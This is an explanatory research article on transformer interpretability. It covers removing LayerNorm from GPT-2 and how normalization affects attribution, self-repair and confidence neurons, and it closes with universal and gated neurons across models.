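Researchers can remove a component from a trained model instead of training a new model for every change. In 2024, Heimersheim removed the LayerNorms from GPT-2 Small by switching them off during fine-tuning. In 2025, Baroni and colleagues, including Heimersheim, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They only had to remove the division by each vector's own scale, which RMSNorm also performs, because the rest of LayerNorm can be folded into neighbouring weights.

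### A constant in place of the scale

Baroni and colleagues replaced each LayerNorm with

$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = g\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+b,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is a fixed number, the average scale of the tokens in the training text at the moment of replacement. LayerNorm divides a vector of scale 20 by 20 and a vector of scale 10 by 10. With $\bar\sigma=10$, FakeLN divides both by 10, so the longer vector enters the next layer at twice the usual size.

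Replacing all of GPT-2's LayerNorms at once failed when Heimersheim tried it, even though most tokens in GPT-2 have similar scales. The loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, and further training did not fix this. (Guessing uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8.) Replacing the LayerNorms gradually, with some fine-tuning in between, worked.

Baroni and colleagues first replaced the LayerNorms that feed the MLPs, from the first layer to the last, then those that feed the queries and keys, then those that feed the values, and finally the one before the logits. In GPT-2 Small, they made the first replacement at step 20 and the last at step 104, and stopped training at step 300, after about 157 million tokens. GPT-2 XL took 800 steps. The loss often jumped after a replacement, most of all for the MLP LayerNorms, then fell over the next steps.

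The first token of a text and the marker that ends a text have much larger scales than other tokens. Heimersheim gave them a separate constant and withdrew it near the end of fine-tuning. Baroni and colleagues instead added an auxiliary loss at the final normalization,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\,\mathbb E_t\big[(\sigma_t-\hat\sigma)^2\big],$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the scale at position $t$, $\hat\sigma$ is the average over ordinary tokens and $\lambda$ sets the strength. It penalizes any token whose scale differs from the rest. An early version of the method without this loss worked on GPT-2 Small but failed on the larger models.

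The control for each model was fine-tuned for the same number of steps with every LayerNorm in place, but without the auxiliary loss. A difference between the control and the LayerNorm-free model could therefore come from removing LayerNorm or from the auxiliary loss.

### What the removal cost

The table gives the average loss per token on OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used for fine-tuning, and on the Pile, a more varied collection.

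| GPT-2 size | OpenWebText: original | Control | LayerNorm-free | Pile: original | Control | LayerNorm-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.845 | 2.851 | 2.885 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.516 | 2.575 | 2.658 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.532 | 2.623 | 2.750 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.444 | 2.467 | 130.220 |

On OpenWebText, the LayerNorm-free models beat the originals at every size, but only because they had just trained on that kind of text. Their loss was 0.01 to 0.07 higher than the control's. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, so LayerNorm's division seems to help a little. Heimersheim estimated that a gap of 0.05 for his own GPT-2 Small is roughly equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

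Three of the 10,000 Pile sequences caused the XL model's loss of 130. They contain characters or combinations of characters, such as a form feed after a line break, that never occur in OpenWebText. After those characters, the model predicted very badly, with losses of up to five million on a single token. The model's median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. A working final LayerNorm limits the logits by giving the last vector a fixed length. A constant divisor doesn't limit them, so an unfamiliar input that produces a very long vector also produces enormous logits.

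LayerNorm can be removed without causing this failure. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) gradually removed all of GPT-2 XL's LayerNorms at the same time, and their model scored 2.65 on the Pile. Their auxiliary loss holds the scale of the final stream to a fixed target, whereas the target used by Baroni and colleagues changes with each batch. The fixed target may be why the model avoided the failure, but a single run is not enough to establish this.

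### Removal with RMSNorm and SwiGLU

Kanavalau and colleagues also tried the method on the parts that newer models use. They trained eight-layer models with RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary positions on simple stories, at sizes from 1 to 30 million parameters and with six seeds each. In place of each RMSNorm they used a mixture,

$$\alpha\; g\odot\frac{x}{s(x)}+(1-\alpha)\,c\;\tilde g\odot x,$$

with $c$ a constant and $\tilde g$ a second learned gain. During training they lowered $\alpha$ from 1 to 0, so that the models ended up without the division. At 30 million parameters, the ordinary models reached a loss of 1.277, models that kept only the final RMSNorm 1.286, and models without any 1.287. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.004, so the cost is real but small.

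The final normalization has a separate effect: it prevents the model from increasing its logits by lengthening the last vector, because it divides out the extra length. Larger logits can lower the loss without any more information about the text. For example, if the correct token has a logit of 2 and its only rival a logit of 0, the loss is 0.127, and doubling both logits lowers it to 0.018. Without the final normalization, the logits kept growing during training unless the auxiliary loss limited them.

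A constant divisor is probably riskier in a large gated model, where activations can grow with the square of the input's size. If a token's vector enters an MLP at nine times the usual size, a SwiGLU neuron's activation can grow 81-fold, while a GELU neuron's can grow about ninefold. Large Llama-style models have such tokens, and Kanavalau and colleagues note that their experiments do not cover outliers that large. None of these studies removed the normalization from a released model such as Llama or Qwen.

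LayerNorm removal still works with a different activation function in a model the size of GPT-2 Small. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, wanted a network simple enough for a program to prove statements about its circuits. The model's MLPs used LeakyReLU, whose graph is two straight lines, and its attention used sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give a token exactly zero attention. Removing all 25 LayerNorms raised the loss by only 0.0087. However, the removal took 5,000 extra training steps that the comparison model did not have, so the true increase may be larger.

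### Taking the division out is not the same as training without it

All these experiments removed normalization from networks that had been trained with it. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) instead describes a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained from scratch without LayerNorm. The model's largest attention score rose from 40,000 to about six billion, and training broke down at step 6,781. Normalizing only the input to the queries and keys kept training stable, but the final loss was 3.21 to 3.23, compared with 3.03 to 3.06 for ordinary GPT-2.

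The removal experiments show that a trained GPT-2 can work without LayerNorm's division, with only slightly worse performance. They leave open whether a model trained without the division from the start would learn the same circuits, because the LayerNorm-free models started with GPT-2's circuits and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning left little time for new ones to form.

An explanation worked out on the LayerNorm-free model may not apply to the original GPT-2. Heimersheim leaves this open, and Baroni and colleagues recommend caution because the models' internals are similar but not identical. This matters less to someone who wants to understand any capable language model rather than GPT-2 specifically, since the modified model is itself a working language model with one fewer obstacle to analysis.

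### How a shared scale hides a head's effect

Direct logit attribution freezes the final LayerNorm scale, which introduces an error. Baroni and colleagues measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences. It was 49% of the average true effect in the original model and 58% in the control, with wide confidence intervals (30% to 66% and 39% to 75%). The error was zero in the LayerNorm-free model.

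The zero follows from the equations. Once the divisor is constant, each component's vector passes through the same fixed matrix on its way to the logits, so a component contributes the same amount whatever the others write. The size of the error in the ordinary models is more interesting, and a little algebra shows where it comes from. Let $\ell$ be a token's logit, $a$ the part of it that direct logit attribution credits to a head, $S$ the scale of the final stream and $S'$ the scale without that head. Leaving out biases,

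$$a-\text{true effect}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)(\ell-a).$$

The error is proportional to the rest of the logit. Suppose the logit is 12, the head's credit is 0.5 and removing the head shrinks the scale by 2%, so that $S/S'\approx1.02$. The error is then $0.02\times11.5=0.23$, and the true effect is 0.27 rather than 0.5. Most heads contribute only a small part of the logit, so even a slight change in scale can make their credit badly wrong.

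Ablations run into the same problem. Researchers have often found that removing a component does less damage than its direct effect would suggest, a phenomenon called self-repair. The obvious explanation is that later heads and MLPs take over the lost work. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that normalization alone can produce part of the effect. If no later component reacts to the ablation, the logit changes by

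$$\Delta\ell=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\ell+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta a,$$

where $S'$ is now the scale after the ablation and $\Delta a$ the change in the head's own credit. In the example, $\Delta a=-0.5$, so the logit changes by $0.24-0.51=-0.27$. Nearly half of the expected loss is missing, although no other component has done anything new. With $S/S'=1.05$ the logit would even rise, by about 0.08. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they set the output of a last-layer head in Pythia-160M to zero. Since Pythia's layers are parallel, nothing but the final LayerNorm comes after that head.

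The normalization scale usually shrinks when a head is ablated. When a head strongly promotes the right token, other components probably do too, so the head's vector points partly along the residual stream and removing it makes the stream shorter. Rushing and Nanda studied one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. They therefore advise against zero ablation, or suggest freezing the normalization scale during the ablation.

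### How much self-repair comes from normalization

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models, though in some places they describe this figure as a share of the self-repair. The estimate is rough. They used only the tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, and they capped the share for each token between 0% and 100% because the raw ratios were too erratic to average. They warn that, with the cap, 30% could partly mean that normalization more than made up for the head on 30% of tokens and did little on the rest.

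Rushing and Nanda point out that the argument applies equally to RMSNorm, and Llama 7B was among the models where they found self-repair. Gemma 2 also normalizes outputs inside each layer, which adds further rescaling.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested four newer models with RMSNorm and gated MLPs (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) and found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. The gap between 30% and 4.5% is no evidence that self-repair works differently in newer models, because the two figures measure different things. The 30% is a share of the direct effect, while the 4.5% is a share of the compensation. The interventions also differed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu changed one or two MLP neurons instead of a whole head, and gave each neuron the activation it has on an opposite statement, which probably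 changes the stream's length much less. Testing for a real difference would require running the same ablations on both older and newer models.

Ahmad and colleagues' account of the remaining compensation does seem to carry over between architectures. Their models classified statements as true or false, and in each model one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the answer. As the researchers weakened the signal from these neurons in steps, the contributions of later components changed almost linearly. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. One such neuron in Llama 3 went from lowering the correct answer's score by 0.10 to raising it by 0.25.

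On this view, the component that seems to compensate for an ablation was already opposing the signal, and the ablation only stops it from doing so. Rushing and Nanda had also found neurons like this, but thought self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal. If that holds up, at least this part of self-repair works the same way under LayerNorm with GELU as under RMSNorm with gated MLPs.

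*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-2 on indirect object identification, a much-studied task in which the model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the name copying, yet ablating all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalization scales, the backup heads became easier to detect. If rescaling had produced the apparent backup, freezing the scales should have weakened it.

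*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. The corrections were stronger in Gemma 2, but they were also present in OLMo 2, which does not normalize the inputs of its sub-layers, so input normalization can hardly be the whole cause. RMSNorm could still contribute, because normalizing a sub-layer's input removes information about the length of the residual stream vector, and the sub-layer may then write too much.

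Baroni and colleagues did not measure how much LayerNorm's rescaling contributes to self-repair, but the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 models would allow a direct test, since this rescaling cannot occur in them. Ablating the same heads in these models and in the controls would show how much self-repair remains without rescaling.

### Why attribution patching did not improve

Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for each activation that one wants to test. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once from a gradient:

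$$\Delta\approx\nabla_a f(x_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}}),$$

where $f$ is the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two logits, and $a$ is the activation to patch. The estimate assumes that $f$ keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from the old activation to the new one.

LayerNorm violates this assumption. Suppose that $f$ is the second entry of a vector after scaling it to length one, and that we patch $(1,0)$ with $(0,10)$. The true value of $f$ goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient predicts a change of 10. The estimate would be exact if we divided by a constant instead of the vector's length. Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for this method, so one could reasonably expect better estimates after removing it.

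Baroni and colleagues tested whether removing LayerNorm makes attribution patching more accurate, using 480 indirect-object prompts. They patched the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching is known to do badly. For each layer, they summed the errors over all token positions and subtracted the LayerNorm-free model's total from the control's. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so removing LayerNorm did not make the method more accurate.

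They conclude that other nonlinearities must be responsible, but don't identify which. The softmax in attention is a good candidate. If a head gives a token 0.1% of its attention and a patch raises that token's score by 7, the gradient predicts that the weight will increase by 0.7 percentage points, but it rises to about 52%. Removing LayerNorm doesn't fix this error, and patching a token's whole residual stream can easily change scores by that much.

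This also explains why only one of the two tools benefited. The final normalization is the only nonlinear step between the final stream and the logits, so direct logit attribution becomes exact without it. An earlier layer's stream also passes through the softmax and GELU of every layer in between, and removing LayerNorm leaves those in place. However, the test covers only one task and one kind of patch. Removing LayerNorm might help more when patching a single head, which changes the stream less.

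### The first token loses its long vector

In ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector has a length of about 500 in the earliest layers and grows to about 3,600 in layer 3, nearly ten times the length of other tokens' vectors. Baroni and colleagues found that in the LayerNorm-free model, the first token's vector stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout. They attribute the jump in the ordinary model to attention in layer 3, whereas in Llama 2 7B an MLP writes the extreme values. If they are right, ordinary GPT-2 Medium and Llama 2 7B show the same phenomenon but produce it in different kinds of sub-layer.

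The auxiliary loss directly penalizes differences in scale between tokens, but it is probably not the only cause of this change. Baroni and colleagues saw the same basic change in runs without it, though they give no figures for those runs. Dividing by a constant is itself a strong pressure toward vectors of similar length. If the divisor suits vectors of length 400, a vector of length 3,600 enters the next sub-layer nine times as large as the inputs its weights were trained on.

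Attention sinks declined much less. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% in the original model to 45.3% in the LayerNorm-free model. Baroni and colleagues report no such figure for the control, so ordinary fine-tuning might account for some of the drop. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) also finds that shrinking the massive activation tended to weaken the sinks, but not predictably. GPT-2's heads could also use the first token's learned position vector to attend to it, even when its vector in the residual stream is no longer unusually long.

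The shorter vectors are also consistent with the idea that massive activations protect earlier layers from large gradients at the sink, because a constant divisor removes that protection. But with a constant divisor, the extra length also disrupts the forward pass, so this experiment doesn't show which effect caused the vectors in GPT-2 to become shorter.

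## Confidence neurons under LayerNorm, RMSNorm and no normalization

A confidence neuron, also called an entropy neuron, is a last-layer neuron that makes the model's output distribution flatter or more peaked but hardly changes the ranking of the tokens. In the standard account, these neurons work through the final normalization's division by scale. Researchers have tested two predictions of this account: that the neurons work just as well under RMSNorm as under LayerNorm, and that they stop working in the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 models.

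### Flattening the output without reordering it

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explain the mechanism in two steps. The neuron first writes a vector $v$ in a direction that the output matrix $W_U$ almost ignores, so that $W_U v\approx 0$. The final normalization then divides the whole stream by a larger scale. With gain and bias folded into the weights, the new logits are

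$$\frac{W_U(r+v)}{s(r+v)}\;\approx\;\frac{s(r)}{s(r+v)}\cdot\frac{W_U\,r}{s(r)},$$

where $r$ is the final stream without the neuron's contribution. Every logit shrinks by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

Suppose that $W_U r$ gives three tokens the values 6, 4 and 2, and that the neuron doubles the scale from 2 to 4:

| Scale | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.83 |
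| 4 | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 51%, 31%, 19% | 1.02 |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It rises here, although the first token remains the favourite.

If $v$ is at right angles to $r$, it has to be 1.73 times as long as $r$ to double the scale. At half the length of $r$, it raises the scale by 12%, and at a tenth, by only 0.5%. The neuron can also make the output more peaked. If the stream already has a component in the ignored directions, writing in the opposite direction to that component shortens the stream and so reduces the scale.

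### Finding the neurons in GPT-2

Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov noticed these neurons in GPT-2 in 2023. Wes Gurnee and colleagues later found them independently, named them entropy neurons and suggested that they regulate the output's entropy. What stood out was an odd combination in the weights. The neurons have long output vectors, which weight decay penalizes during training, yet these vectors seem to do almost nothing to the logits. To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues looked for a large $\|w_{\text{out}}\|$ together with a small value of

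$$\text{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}})=\text{Var}_t\big[\cos(w_U^{(t)},\,w_{\text{out}})\big],$$

where $w_U^{(t)}$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $t$. The variance is small if the neuron pushes all tokens about equally, and an equal push on all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

They then broke $W_U$ down into perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value that measures how much the matrix scales inputs along it. In GPT-2 Small, the singular values drop almost to zero around the 755th of 768. The confidence neurons write almost entirely into the dozen or so directions after the drop, which form the effective null space.

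To test whether the neurons act through LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average and measured the absolute change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured this with the final LayerNorm scale free to change (the total effect) and with the scale frozen at its original value (the direct effect). For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects were about the same. For the six confidence neurons, the total effect was much larger, and for some the direct effect was a small fraction of the total. Direct logit attribution also freezes the scale, so it would assign these neurons very little effect.

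The strongest of the six, neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer, makes the model less confident. It slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active when a text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model 100 tokens twice and, during the repetition, kept the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average. The output's entropy fell by up to 70%, and by up to 20% on naturally occurring repetitions.

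Part of the neuron's input comes from an induction head in layer 5. When the researchers forced this head to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average during repetitions, the activation stayed near 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mostly to a general signal that the text is repeating rather than to the particular token being copied.

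### The same mechanism under RMSNorm

Stolfo and colleagues repeated the causal test in several other models. The last column of the table gives $1-\text{direct effect}/\text{total effect}$ for the confidence neurons. This is only roughly the share of their effect that goes through the final normalization, because the direct effect and the effect through normalization can partly cancel. Gemma 2B is the two-billion-parameter model of the first Gemma family, not a Gemma 2 model.

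| Model | Normalization | MLP | Effect through the final scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | LayerNorm | GELU | about 80% |
| Phi-2 | LayerNorm | GELU | about 80% |
| Llama 2 7B | RMSNorm | SwiGLU | about 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | LayerNorm | GELU | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | RMSNorm | GeGLU | 30–40% |

The strong and weak groups both include every normalization formula and both gated and ungated MLPs, so neither normalization nor gating alone can explain the difference between them. Stolfo and colleagues suspect dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, and the version trained with it had smaller singular values in $W_U$, most clearly among the last ten or so. That would give confidence neurons more room to write to the residual stream with little direct effect on the logits, but the comparison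 covered only the output matrix, not the neurons.

The mechanism can work under RMSNorm as well as LayerNorm because it doesn't need mean subtraction. Only the division turns a longer residual stream into smaller logits. The two differ only in whether a confidence neuron can use the all-ones direction $\mathbf 1$. LayerNorm removes anything written along $\mathbf 1$ before computing the scale, so the neuron cannot use it. Under RMSNorm, a vector along $\mathbf 1$ does lengthen the stream, so a neuron could use it if $W_U$ ignored that direction.

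Gating should also matter little. A SwiGLU neuron can write its output vector with either sign, but both signs lengthen the stream equally unless the stream already has a component along that vector.

The strongest confidence neuron in Llama 2 7B, number 3228 in the last layer, also behaves like its GPT-2 counterpart. When Stolfo and colleagues limited its activation to the average, entropy fell, and the loss rose on wrong predictions and fell on correct ones. In both models, confidence neurons were among the last-layer neurons whose activations changed most during repetition. But the researchers manipulated induction heads only in GPT-2 Small, so it is unclear whether induction heads also influence the confidence neurons in Llama.

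Both the phenomenon and the last part of the algorithm, from the neuron to the logits, therefore carry over to RMSNorm and SwiGLU. Stolfo and colleagues found the neurons in the last layer of every model, but they searched only that layer, so this is no evidence that the location is universal.

Where a model normalizes could matter more than which formula it uses. All the models in the table normalize only the inputs of their sub-layers. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalize each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so a last-layer neuron that wrote a very large vector would mostly shrink the contributions of the other neurons in its MLP. This would reduce the last layer's influence on the prediction instead of scaling all logits equally, so it could change their order. Ablating neurons first with the final normalization scale free to change, and then with it frozen, would show whether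 these models have working confidence neurons.

### The same weights without the division

For the LayerNorm-free models, Baroni and colleagues ranked last-layer neurons by $\|w_{\text{out}}\|$ divided by LogitVar. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons (1083, 1108 and 3144) ranked highest in the original model, the control fine-tuned with LayerNorm, and the LayerNorm-free model. The effective null space remained in both fine-tuned models, though it was slightly smaller, and the neurons still wrote mostly into it.

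Replacing each neuron's activation with its average changed the original model's loss, most of all for neuron 3144. The effect was weaker in the control and disappeared in the LayerNorm-free model. Ablating all three neurons together lowered the original model's entropy by over 3% but changed its loss by only 0.1%, as expected of neurons that mainly adjust confidence. Neither entropy nor loss changed in the LayerNorm-free model.

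The loss of function follows almost directly from the equation, because adding $v$ barely changes the logits when the divisor is constant and $W_U v\approx0$. The experiment also shows that fine-tuning did not give these neurons another function. It is not very surprising that their weights stayed the same. With a learning rate of at most 0.0006 and weight decay of 0.01, the usual form of weight decay would shrink an unused weight by only about 0.3% over the 500 steps of fine-tuning. There is no obvious reason why a model trained without normalization from the start would develop such neurons.

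The LayerNorm-free models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.034 without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues report 0.0019 for the original model, but this is probably a misprint for 0.019, since their confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. With that correction, the error nearly doubled.

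The missing confidence neurons explain only part of this. Ablating the top three confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by a little over 3%, while the LayerNorm-free model's entropy was about 12% lower. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three in the control lowered its entropy to the LayerNorm-free model's level, about 2.785, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, nearly all of the original gap. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi et al., 2025) likewise finds that calibration takes shape throughout the forward pass, not only at the final projection.

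Fine-tuning itself may also have contributed to the fall in entropy. Baroni and colleagues give no entropy for the GPT-2 Medium control, but they do for GPT-2 XL:

| GPT-2 XL | Entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Control | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| LayerNorm-free | 2.381 | 0.025 |

Here ordinary fine-tuning lowered entropy more than fine-tuning with LayerNorm removal did. Only the LayerNorm-free model became worse calibrated, and only slightly.

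GPT-2 XL's confidence neurons also behaved differently. Baroni and colleagues write that ablating the top three in the original model made it more confident rather than less. They probably reversed the wording, because the smaller models also became more confident after this ablation. If XL became less confident, its top neurons may write in the opposite direction to what is already in the null space, which would reduce the norm of the residual stream.

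### Newer models, and matching neurons by their weights

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for confidence neurons in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2. They selected neurons with a low LogitVar whose output vectors lay mostly in the effective null space. In Llama 3, this selected about ten of the last layer's 14,336 neurons. These neurons had shorter output vectors than the rest, unlike in GPT-2. Gating may explain this, because larger input weights can make up for a gated neuron's short output vector. The length of the output vector alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a gated neuron writes.

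Tighidet and colleagues then gave each model a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could copy "Italy" or answer "France" from what it had learned in training. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages changed the kind of answer in 0.1% to 1.0% of cases. This effect was larger than that of 99% of random groups of neurons in Llama 3 and Phi-1.5, but of only 91% in Mistral. The clearest shift was in Llama 3, which switched to copying on 6.2% of the prompts where it had given neither answer, compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

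These changed answers are weak evidence for the mechanism under RMSNorm, because the models always output their top-ranked token and dividing all logits by the same number cannot change which token ranks first. The changes must come from the small direct effect the neurons still have on particular logits. Testing the path through RMSNorm in Llama 3 would require measuring entropy or loss, first with the normalization scale free to vary and then with it frozen, as Stolfo and colleagues did in Llama 2.

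*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) uses only model weights to test whether confidence neurons explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. For versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, it takes the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors and picks the ten with the lowest LogitVar. Between 8 and 10 of these neurons were the same before and after post-training, with nearly identical weights, so the paper concludes that they cannot explain the change in confidence.

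That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If Llama 3.1 resembles Llama 3, requiring output vectors with large norms may exclude the neurons that Tighidet and colleagues selected. More importantly, the GPT-2 experiments show that a neuron can keep its recognizable weights and lose its effect. The loss was complete when LayerNorm's division was removed, and partial even in the control, which kept LayerNorm. A neuron's effect also depends on how strongly earlier layers activate it and on the norm of the rest of the residual stream, and post-training can change both. Matching weights can suggest which neurons to compare, but showing that they still do the same job requires ablating them in each model.

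## Single neurons in ungated and gated models

Confidence neurons turn up in many models, but most neurons have no close counterpart elsewhere, even in models that differ only in random seed. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five such GPT-2 Medium models and found that about one neuron in eighty had a close match in the others. That low rate is the baseline for comparisons between gated and ungated neurons.

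### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee and colleagues ran all five models on the same 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first model, they searched each of the others for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most strongly. With 98,304 candidates per model, the best match can look good by luck. They therefore subtracted a baseline, the best correlation with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

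$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j\rho_{ij}^{m}-\max_j\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big),$$

where $m$ runs over the other four models, $\rho$ is the correlation with a neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a mixture. If individual neurons had no special role in a layer, mixtures would match just as well and the excess would be near zero.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation reached 0.5, though there is no natural cutoff. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 neurons met this cutoff. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M (1.3%) but higher in GPT-2 Small (4.2%). Matching neurons tended to be at similar depths.

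Universal neurons are usually inactive but activate strongly on a few specific inputs. The most common kind responds to a particular word or part of a word, usually in the first two layers, and 18 of the 26 letters each have their own neuron. Others respond to the previous token, to grammatical features such as negation, or to topics such as places in Canada. Still others, in the first three layers, respond to a token's absolute position in the text. These position neurons seem the least likely to carry over to Llama, which has no position vectors in its residual stream.

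Gurnee and colleagues also grouped neurons by their effect on the output. From about the middle of the network, more and more neurons raise the probability of a particular set of tokens, such as years. In the last layers, neurons that lower the probability of such tokens outnumber them. This order held in all five GPT-2 Medium models and largely held in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

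*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) examined five GPT-2 Small models after 25%, 50% and 75% of training to see when universal neurons form. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% to 5.6% and then 5.7%, so most universal neurons must form in the first quarter of training, which the study did not examine. Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and over 90% in the last two layers.

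Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more than setting non-universal ones to zero, with the largest effect in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues write that zeroing *all* non-universal neurons had little effect. If that were literally true, GPT-2 would predict almost as well without 94% of its MLP neurons, so the control was probably a sample about as large as the universal set. Even then, universal neurons tend to have larger weights than others, which could explain part of their larger effect.

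### Matching gated neurons to ungated ones

Nobody appears to have matched individual neurons between a gated and an ungated language model trained on the same data. The closest work, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), matched neurons across released models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. It counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated counterpart over about 10 million tokens.

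The number of matches grew with the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so the matched share falls by about 60%. The number of neurons shared by Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, which use GELU, ReLU and SwiGLU respectively, followed the same kind of curve. Some neurons therefore respond to much the same inputs with or without gating. But the families also differ in training data and other components, and the study has no seed baseline for Qwen2.5, so the counts can't show how much gating reduces the number of matches.

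The method may also miss many gated neurons, because the sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary. Dravid and colleagues use the signed correlation, so a Qwen2.5 neuron whose activations are exactly the negative of a Pythia neuron's scores −1 and is not counted as a match. This could hide about half of the one-to-one matches. Using the absolute value of the correlation would recover them.

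*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trains small ReLU, GELU, ReGLU (with a ReLU in its gate) and SwiGLU networks on the same synthetic data with 50 clusters. It scores each specialized neuron by the share of its squared activation that comes from a single cluster. It does not match neurons across networks, so two networks could get similar scores even if their neurons had specialized in different ways.

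Some of the models needed for a proper test already exist. Sun and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models with SwiGLU and with GELU on the same text. Training each again with a second seed would provide the missing baseline, which is how much models differ when only the seed changes.

### Six classes of gated neuron

Models can still be compared by the kinds of neurons they have, without matching individual neurons. Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by the angles between their weight vectors. The cosine between a neuron's input and output weights shows whether it adds to the direction it reads (positive), subtracts from it (negative) or writes to a different direction (near zero). The cosine between gate and output weights shows whether the neuron also writes along its gate direction. The sign of this second cosine has no meaning by itself, because flipping the signs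 of the input and output weights together reverses it without changing what the neuron computes.

Gerstner and Schütze treat a cosine as clearly nonzero if its absolute value exceeds 0.5, which gives six classes. The examples below come from the last layers of OLMo 7B.

| Class | Input–output cosine | Gate–output cosine, ignoring sign | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Adds "review" when the stream already leans towards "review" |
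| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Up to 0.5 | Adds "well" after "Oh" when gate and input both detect "well" |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | Lowers "again", often where "meanwhile" or "instead" comes next |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Up to 0.5 | Adds "these" when the stream leans away from "these" and towards "nowadays" |
| Proportional change | −0.5 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Adds or subtracts "when", depending on how strongly the stream represents time words |
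| Orthogonal output | −0.5 to 0.5 | Up to 0.5 | Adds "there" when the stream suggests a place word such as "here" |

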